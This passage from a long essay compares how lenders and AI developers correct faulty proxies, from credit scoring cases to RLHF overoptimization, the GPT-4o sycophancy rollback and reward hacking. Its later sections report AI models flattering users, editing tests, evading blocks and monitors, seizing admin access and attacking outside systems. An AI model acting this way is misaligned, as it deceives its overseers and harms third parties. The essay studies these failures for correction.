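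Falling house prices also raised defaults on the later loans, independently of screening. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year and gave it the actual change in house prices, about half the error remained. The model had also missed defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. But default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitization, so the loss of soft information is probably only part of the explanation.

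The correction came after investors lost money. An index tied to the top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's changed its model to predict about 60% more defaults on loans with no documentation. The change came four months after the index began to fall and about six years after the errors began. Outcomes for the 2001 loans were complete by the end of 2003, so anyone could have found the problem then by comparing them with an older model's predictions. Lenders had little reason to check, because they had sold most of the risk.

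Standard & Poor's adjustment made the forecast more realistic but did not restore the missing information. It also raised the predicted risk of all borrowers without documents, including self-employed people who would have repaid. Congress addressed the cause more directly in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required mortgage lenders to make a good-faith check that borrowers could repay. That restored some screening, although a rule can enforce only checks that leave a written record.

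### Medical debt

Debt collectors can report unpaid medical bills to the credit bureaus, the companies that keep people's credit records. Older scoring formulas treated these debts like any other unpaid bill. But people often fall behind on medical bills because of a billing mistake or a dispute with an insurer, and some don't know about the debt until a collector calls. An unpaid medical bill is therefore a poor proxy for how someone handles a loan.

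In May 2014, the CFPB measured how much credit scores underrated people with medical debt. Brevoort and Kambara (2014), in *Data point*, used about five million anonymous credit records to compare people's scores in September 2011 with how they had handled their debts by September 2013. People with medical debts in collection repaid about as well as people who scored roughly ten points higher, according to American Banker's *CFPB Study Targets Changes to Credit Scoring for Medical Debt*. The CFPB added that the scoring formulas might also not be rewarding people for paying off such debts.

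The scoring company FICO was already changing its formula. *Medical Debt Unfairly Hurts Credit Scores, CFPB Says* (2014) reported a FICO spokesman's statement that FICO Score 9, due later that year, would give medical collections less weight. The new formula also ignored collection debts that people had paid. This is a good example of continual correction in lending, because a developer improved its proxy without a lawsuit or a scandal. FICO also had a commercial reason to make the change, since its customers want to tell good risks from bad ones and a formula that underrates reliable people does that less well.

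But a new formula helps only the people whose lenders use it, and many lenders kept the old one. The credit bureaus could reach everyone by changing the records, because a debt missing from the file can't lower any version of the score, but they did this much later. In July 2022 they removed medical debts that people had paid and began waiting a year before listing unpaid ones. In April 2023 they dropped medical debts under $500, which Duarte, Fonseca and two colleagues found had little or no effect on access to credit.

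The CFPB then tried to remove the rest. It proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that June, citing its own 2014 study, and finalized it in January 2025. The rule would have stopped lenders from considering unpaid medical bills and taken them off the credit reports of about 15 million people, according to CBS News' *Federal judge reverses a CFPB rule to strip medical debt*. A credit union group and the credit bureaus' trade association sued.

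After the change of administration, the CFPB joined the plaintiffs in asking a federal judge in Texas to strike down its own medical debt rule, and on July 11, 2025, the judge struck down all of it. Mondaq's *Federal judge vacates CFPB medical debt rule* reports that two people with medical debts and two clinics that help such people had tried to defend the rule. The judge held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets credit bureaus report medical debts and lenders use them, as long as a code hides the provider and the treatment. The trade association CDIA, in *Federal court finds that FCRA expressly permits credit reports to include medical* (2025), reads the decision as overriding state bans as well.

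The ruling concerned what Congress had authorized, so it did not affect the finding that old scores overstate the risk. It also left the bureaus' own removals in place. One can reasonably argue that the rule went too far anyway. The 2014 study found that medical debt predicts a borrower's risk less well than its weight in the formulas implied, not that it has no predictive value. Giving it less weight would keep whatever information it contains, which a ban discards.

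### Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept the old scores

FICO's 2014 repair made almost no difference to mortgage applicants. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control, buy most conventional American mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities, so lenders effectively have to follow their rules. According to their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026), the two companies had required the same "Classic FICO" scores for nearly 30 years. They and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), began working to replace these scores in 2014.

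FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) explains why the two companies were in no hurry. They had compared Classic FICO with FICO 9 and with VantageScore 3.0, a competing score owned jointly by the three credit bureaus. The newer scores were slightly more accurate and treated medical debt less harshly. But both companies run software that also considers income, savings and the down payment, and this software predicted defaults better than any of the scores did. FHFA concluded that a new score would bring "only marginal benefits".

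Switching would also be expensive, because many businesses had built the old score into their work. Mortgage insurers would have to recalculate their premiums and file the new rates with every state, and investors would have to rebuild the models they use to price securities. Lenders and others expected the switch to take one to two years and wanted everyone to move on the same timetable.

These are good reasons for caution, but the comparison probably understated the benefits. It measured accuracy on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, so it left out anyone a lender had turned away because of an old hospital bill. The score also mattered outside the companies' software, because it was used to set minimum requirements for some loans, the companies' fees and the price of mortgage insurance.

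The replacement then moved slowly, as the regulator's own timeline in FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) records.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | FHFA stops its review to write rules for a new law that requires a process for approving scores |
| November 2020 | FHFA approves Classic FICO again |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 and plans to require both |
| January 2025 | FHFA drops the target date of late 2025 and sets no new one |
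| July 2025 | FHFA decides to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders can start using VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders can use it |

As of December 2026, FICO 10T is still not eligible, and Classic FICO has no retirement date. One delay was contractual. Investors wanted to study past FICO 10T scores before the switch, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not agree with FICO on terms for publishing them until December 2025.

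Few lenders have switched so far. Lenders used VantageScore 4.0 for about 9% of the mortgages that the two companies securitized from May through August, according to a count by the score's owner reported in Inman's *NAR praises FHFA move on VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring* (2026). About 50 lenders took part in that pilot. A mortgage executive with 44 years in the business expects it to take a long time for the new score to become standard, according to *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026). The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) will accept both new scores from January 1, 2027. When it set that date in September, no lender had publicly committed to using them for FHA loans, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*.

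The new arrangement may also create a problem that FHFA warned about in 2017. If lenders could choose between two scores, they might submit whichever was higher, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would take on more risk than they charged for. To prevent this, FHFA proposed making each lender commit to one score for a fixed period, such as a year. The 2026 rules instead let lenders choose separately for every loan. At the end of September, the two companies also aligned their fees across the two scores.

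Suppose the two scores have the same average but typically differ by 16 points for any one borrower. A lender that always submits the higher score will raise its borrowers' average by eight points without any change in how likely they are to repay. FHFA says it will add safeguards "as appropriate". The two companies have begun disclosing VantageScore results alongside the older scores. If both scores appear for the same loan, investors should be able to see whether lenders are submitting the higher one. Without such a check, lenders could sell loans that look safer than they are, as they did before 2007.

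### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, an online lending platform launched in 2014, uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. The company said that using data such as an applicant's education would help people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company.

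Upstart changed how it used education data within about six months, before any outsider had tested its model. It had been grouping colleges by their incoming students' average admission test scores, and it switched to their graduates' average income. It also adjusted that income for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for that category, the college now counts as 10% above the overall average.

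In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. No court or regulator ordered this. Upstart gave the monitor its data and allowed public reports, unlike PredPol, which had kept its forecasts private and never adopted the fairer version of its algorithm that its founders had worked out.

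The monitor found no sign that any single input to Upstart's model was standing in for race. But Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants' rate, the threshold below which the monitor checked whether another model could do the same job with a smaller gap. The comparison did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness, so the gap does not show that the model misjudged anyone.

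The monitor's team tried different combinations of inputs and settings to find an alternative model with a smaller gap. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports one that was probably workable. Upstart had by then updated its model, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same search to later versions. Chicago's police had similarly moved on to a new version of their model before RAND finished its evaluation.

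### How accurate is accurate enough

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to decide whether a fairer model was accurate enough. A model's measured error depends partly on which loans are in the test. The monitor split Upstart's data into five parts, tested the model on each and calculated the average error. It estimated that a different set of test loans would move that average by up to 10 points about two-thirds of the time. The monitor argued that since Upstart was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, Upstart should also accept an alternative whose error was within 10 points of the original's.

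Upstart tests two models on the same loans and checks whether the difference between them is real. This is the better way to tell which is more accurate, because an unusual set of loans affects both models, and the effect largely cancels out when they are compared.

The monitor had the stronger argument about whether a small drop in performance should rule out a fairer model. Developers tune the original model to the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score at least slightly worse on it, and with enough data even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. If a fairer model has to match the original exactly, lenders may almost never adopt one. Upstart itself didn't treat every difference as important. It usually skipped updates that reduced the error by less than one point, because the gain would not justify the cost.

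An experiment by the monitor's team suggests that a measured difference in error between two models may mean little in practice. The team trained a standard model and a fairer one on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts of the test. The result is tentative because the team used simpler models than Upstart's, chose the fairer model's inputs using data that included the 2019 loans, and could test only on people whom Upstart had approved.

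The two models may also have differed in how well they predicted early repayment, which costs investors interest and which Upstart's accuracy measure covers along with default. The monitor found that a fairer model could be almost identical to the original at predicting default alone. It also estimated that such a model would directly benefit Upstart financially, while the banks and investors behind the loans would bear the direct effect of any lost accuracy. Upstart said it depended on those partners and that they were very sensitive to accuracy.

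The monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including better tests before each update. It had also developed its own method of reducing gaps, which the monitor did not validate. Upstart planned to use it only when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's, or when the model overestimated the group's risk. The monitor warned that a testing program with too strict a standard for alternatives could "favor process over substantive change".

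Much of the monitor's case rested on disparate-impact law, which can require a lender to adopt a method with less unequal results if it serves the business equally well. The CFPB dropped that test in July 2026, and Upstart has had less legal reason to accept the monitor's standard since then.

### The complaint about Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

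The department published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. It had examined nearly 400,000 applications from New York residents and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. A spouse who only has permission to use the other's card may have much less credit history, though many couples had assumed that sharing their finances meant sharing a credit record. The department criticized the bank's customer service and how poorly it explained its decisions.

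A striking difference between two credit limits was weak evidence of a faulty formula, and outsiders had no way to check the formula. The department could settle the question because it had the power to demand the bank's data. But if women have thinner credit files because their husbands hold the accounts, a formula could pass the department's test by treating similar files alike and still give women less credit. Blattner and Nelson found this problem, which lies in the data themselves, for minority and low-income borrowers.

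### Whether lenders' losses are fixed first

| Case | Fault, and when it came to light | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime default models | Too few predicted defaults; heavy losses from July 2007 | Standard & Poor's raised its predictions in November 2007 | Four months after the losses, about six years after the errors began |
| Medical debt | Overstated risk; measured in May 2014 | New FICO formula in 2014; bureaus' removals in 2022 and 2023; federal rule struck down in 2025 | Months for the formula, eight to nine years for the removals |
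| Mortgage scores | Outdated formula; review began in 2014 | Newer score optional from 2026 | Twelve years, with the old score still in use |
| Upstart's education data | Alleged higher prices for some graduates; February 2020 | New way of grouping colleges by August 2020 | Six months |
| Upstart's approval gap | Lower approval rate for Black applicants; reported in November 2021 | New tests, but no agreed standard for adopting a fairer model | Unresolved when the monitorship ended in 2024 |
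| Apple Card | Alleged lower limits for women; November 2019 | Regulator found no discrimination in March 2021 | Sixteen months to get an answer |

Standard & Poor's responded fastest to a measured loss, and the slowest changes mostly concerned people whom lenders undervalued. This fits the expected pattern, but several cases don't.

FICO quickly fixed an error that mainly hurt borrowers. Upstart changed its education data within six months even though the alleged harm fell on applicants, and public criticism is the most likely reason. The subprime models, however, were wrong for years about defaults that cost investors a great deal of money. Classic FICO is also a counterexample, because lenders and investors kept using it even though a less accurate score costs them some money.

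The cases are easier to explain if we also ask whether the people harmed by a proxy's errors can change it. FICO could rewrite its own formula, and its customers gained from the improvement. Subprime investors bore the losses, not the lenders who could have resumed the interviews. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could change their rules, but only by making thousands of other businesses rebuild their systems for a small gain to each. Refused applicants are in the worst position, because the errors harm them, they can't change the formula, and they usually can't prove that they would have repaid.

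## How failures of AI reward proxies are found and repaired

A chatbot's developer has more control over its proxy than most lenders have over theirs. The developer can change the reward at any time and can pay people to judge any answer the chatbot writes. A lender would have to make a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a language model already trained on example answers, then repeats the steps below.

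| Step | What can go wrong | How a developer can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes two answers to each of many prompts | The answers soon stop resembling what the model writes after more training | Sample again from the newest version |
| People, or another model, pick the better answer | They pick answers that only look better | Change the instructions or the judges |
| The developer fits a reward model to these choices | It picks up a shortcut, such as scoring longer answers higher | Collect more comparisons or use a larger reward model |
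| The language model trains to get higher scores | It drifts toward bad answers that score well | Stop earlier, or penalize drift |
| The developer tests the result and releases it | The tests miss the fault | Add tests, investigate complaints, withdraw the update |

The reward model gives each answer a score, R. The usual formula for the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

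Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores so that these probabilities match the judges' choices as closely as possible.

Sampling again, adding comparisons and stopping earlier reduce the harm from a gap between the reward model and the judges, but only changing how the judges evaluate brings their judgments closer to what people want.

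### How the true score rises and then falls

Overoptimization means training so hard against a proxy reward that true quality falls while the proxy score still rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels. When they then trained a language model against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

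Let d be the distance the language model has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) The gold score, measured from its starting level, was close to

d(α − β log d),

where α reflects the early gains from training and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. The peak comes where the slope is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4 and is back to zero when d is 20.

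Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one. They fitted a similar curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in training methods that have no separate reward model.

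The formula also gives a rough prediction for repeated correction. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Correction over k rounds therefore gains βd log k. With the made-up values above and d = 20, a single round gains nothing, two rounds gain 2.8 and four gain 5.6. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become very short. More rounds also do not reduce the losses built into α, such as those from noise in the reward model's scores.

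### Four rounds of correction

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated correction directly. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and trained the language model against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random starting values.

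Correction worked in most versions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once training went far enough. By the fourth round, it stayed positive when training went equally far, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample, worked less well. Averaging several reward models did not help much unless the models were larger.

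Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they still diverged late in each round, a problem that the average scores partly hid.

The results depended heavily on which language model each round started from. The safest choice was to return to the original language model every time and keep only the improved reward model, though this discarded any gains the language model had made in the previous round. When the researchers continued from the latest language model, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round from a point partway between the previous round's starting and final models led to steady improvement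 on average but did not fix the worst runs.

The calculation by Gao and colleagues should be treated with caution because it assumes that each round starts where the last one ended. This is reasonable if the rounds are short and stop before the peak. Wolf and colleagues let each round run past the peak, and by then a better reward model was not enough to undo the damage.

Both experiments depend on a known true reward. The same gold model judged the answers and graded the results, so the judgments could never be wrong. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out any mismatch between judges' choices and what people intend. The researchers could also see the gold score fall, whereas a developer sees only the proxy score and the results of whatever tests it has thought to run. The experiments therefore show that fresh, accurate judgments can repair a reward model, but not how often real developers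 get such judgments or notice that they need them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

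The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and it decided to release the update.

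The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward was based on. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that counts approval, just as the recommender in Pagan and colleagues' simulation kept predicting the clicks it had caused. The testers' judgment was harder to quantify, but it didn't depend on what users had clicked.

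The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users, AI experts and former executives complained that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was fully deployed for about three days before the rollback began, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

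In the rollback, OpenAI abandoned the new model and returned users to the old one without improving the reward. It then changed its release process by starting to add sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testers, and committing to block a launch over bad behavior even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an early trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. These changes make it more likely that someone will notice the fault next time. OpenAI also promised to refine its training, but did not make clear in its longer account whether the thumbs signal stayed in the reward.

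That summer, after the rollback, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested each other's systems. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that sycophancy still occurred regularly and that models sometimes confirmed delusions. By OpenAI's own assessment in August 2025, its newer GPT-5 had improved substantially on this.

The problem probably also predated the update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts. The withdrawn version was available only in the last days of that month, so most of his conversations were probably with earlier versions.

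In November 2025 users complained again, this time that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints suggest that OpenAI was still having trouble with how its models treated users. But a chatty tone is a different fault from endorsing a delusion, and there seems to be no public sign that the extreme version came back.

### Goblins in the training data

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feedback loop that the company found when it investigated those complaints. A safety researcher had noticed a few odd references to goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to count them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't seem alarming, and the company didn't look into it further for a few months.

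The count rose again with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then checked the reward signal for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

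The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit of using creature metaphors spread beyond it. According to OpenAI, these metaphors scored well, so the model used them more often, and some of its answers became training examples. Training on those examples strengthened the habit, even without the Nerdy setting. Recorded crime feeds a patrol forecast in much the same way, but OpenAI owned all the records in its loop and could search them.

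In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. Those two changes were a full repair because they dealt with the source of the error. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its mentions of goblins rose again. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

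This is one of the best-documented successes for the argument from continual correction. The developer noticed a fault, traced it to the proxy and fixed it without a lawsuit or a regulator. But about four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the personality, and another model picked up the fault during that time. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to find because anyone can search for the word, while no single word reveals that a model is too quick to agree.

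### Coding agents that cheat

Developers training a model to write code can often replace human judges with automatic tests that run the program and check its output. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code. This proxy is harder to game than a person's impression, but an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps) may be able to access the tests themselves.

METR is an independent evaluator that measures what AI agents can do. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that tried to get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. Others changed the tests or found the answer that METR used to check their work. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the tasks robust to cheating. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so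 METR concluded that they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

Later results on this point were less clear. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) caught all five models it tested taking banned shortcuts in cybersecurity exercises. When asked afterward, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. UK AISI used another AI model to read the records of each run, and it treats its cheating rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

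Such monitors seem to work well when the cheating is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming tasks on which agents could easily cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their code. An AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases. Tests hidden from the agents added little, which is surprising because they seem like the natural independent check.

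The simplest repair, asking the model not to cheat, hardly helps. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task on which a model cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The model cheated in 95% of runs when asked to use methods that the task's designer likely intended. Telling it that its work would support Alzheimer's research and asking it to avoid shortcuts lowered the rate only to 70%.

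Closing the loopholes works better. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation. Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, an 87.7% relative reduction, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks. Some models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on more difficult ones, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new situations.

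Agents can also respond to a block by trying another method. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain commands for fetching material from GitHub, a code-hosting site, their agents tried to get around the block with different commands, according to Rogero. Rogero surveyed the evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In training at OpenAI, some of this reasoning included open plans to "fudge" a test or skip the real work. Researchers there found in 2025 that monitoring it helps catch cheating, but that models can learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, which makes the verdict another proxy.

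OpenAI had a much more serious failure in 2026. By Rogero's account, its models spent more than two months of training exploiting an internal software system. They used it at first to pass messages to each other, and later had administrator access. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access and patched the holes but continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tasks they had been given.

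Here the developer patched the symptom and carried on, a pattern Shah did not expect. The patches closed particular holes in the software, but the reward still favored whatever raised the score. In the meantime, training on successful exploits would have strengthened the tendency to exploit such holes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in three cases that summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and that another model took unauthorized actions online in a test by the UK institute. The models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It added tests for the same behavior, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

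Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that one contributing fault, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and it thinks changes to its training tasks are responsible. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary, reports that the company also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. A pause slows a developer down in a competitive market, so it is better evidence of a willingness to correct problems than a promise.

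### What else a model learns when it cheats

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 found that a model that learns to exploit loopholes in coding tests can also start to misbehave in many other ways. As Rogero summarizes it, models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Ordinary RLHF then removed the bad behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer that tested the model mainly by chatting with it would have thought the repair had worked.

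The most successful remedy in that study was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so it doesn't learn to break rules in general. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that later research found gaps in it. The method limits the damage from a faulty reward, which is useful when a developer can't find every loophole, but it doesn't repair the reward, because cheating still earns a high score.

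In a larger experiment published in August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no sign of research sabotage, and the model seemed to seek reward only within its current task. The wider effects therefore seem to depend on how the model is trained. But both studies suggest that fixing a faulty test after training solves only part of the problem, because the model keeps the habits it learned from the test.

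### Cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, based on 25 scenarios in which AI agents could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

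A gap this wide shows that training capable agents doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. If one developer can get the rate below 1% on these scenarios, the others could probably get it well below 50%. The gap also suggests that developers have not all made the same effort, or that some found methods they haven't shared.

We can't tell from the gap whether the low rates came from correction. To find out, we would need results for successive models from one developer on the same test, and a record of what changed in training. The closest evidence we have is a comparison of rankings. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set of software tasks. Six months later, a newer OpenAI model did best in Gray Swan's test. The rates aren't comparable because the tests are different, but such a quick move from last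 place to first is hard to explain without some deliberate change.

Greater capability doesn't obviously explain the low rates. Of the studies Rogero reviews, two found that more capable models mostly cheat more, though in each study one developer's models were an exception. A third found that more capable models cheat less.

A low score could also mean that a model recognized the scenarios as tests, or that its developer had trained it on similar ones. Gray Swan's scenarios are themselves a proxy for honest work, and developers now have a public ranking to optimize. Developers also release new models so quickly that, as with Chicago's list, the version in use may not be the one outsiders tested.

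Even the best rate matters for agents that work all day. If an agent had 100 opportunities to cheat and independently took each one with a probability of 0.8%, the chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it would be over 98%. Real tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios designed to contain them, but Gray Swan also notes that small rates add up and says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

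## Why AI reward proxies should be easier to correct

OpenAI took about four months to trace and remove the reward that led its models to mention goblins, while outsiders waited nine years just to see the forecasts that PredPol sent to the Los Angeles police. The goblin mentions were unusually easy to find, but AI developers also have several advantages that would have greatly helped a police department or a lender.

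### Looking at the missing cases

Police miss unreported crime in places they don't patrol, and lenders can't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Missing cases like these are much less of a problem for AI developers, who can test how a model answers a question that no user has asked. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they can run the same task again on an earlier version.

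OpenAI has agreed to let METR do some of this. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with records of what the model did in training and the output of the company's monitors. With that material, an investigator could work out when a bad habit appeared and whether the reward favored it, whereas researchers studying policing can't go back to 2010 and change how Oakland was patrolled.

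Running a task many times also helps reveal rare faults. Suppose a model cheats in one of every 10,000 runs. In 30,000 runs, the chance of seeing it cheat at least once is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A lender would have to make 30,000 loans to get as many test cases.

But somebody still has to recognize the cheating. Reading 30,000 records at five minutes each would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Investigators had this problem after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators,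 wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

A rating also doesn't show an answer's effects. A developer can pay a doctor to judge a chatbot's medical advice, but usually won't find out whether the person who asked got better. For such effects, the developer is nearly as badly off as the lender.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

FICO improved its formula in 2014, but most mortgage lenders still use the old score. OpenAI, by contrast, restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so when the company changes the model, it changes for everyone.

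This advantage disappears if a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have. Hosted models could also become harder to withdraw as other businesses build them into their own products and need time to test each replacement.

Withdrawal doesn't always remove the fault, either, since a newer model may already have picked it up, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins.

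### Complaints from users

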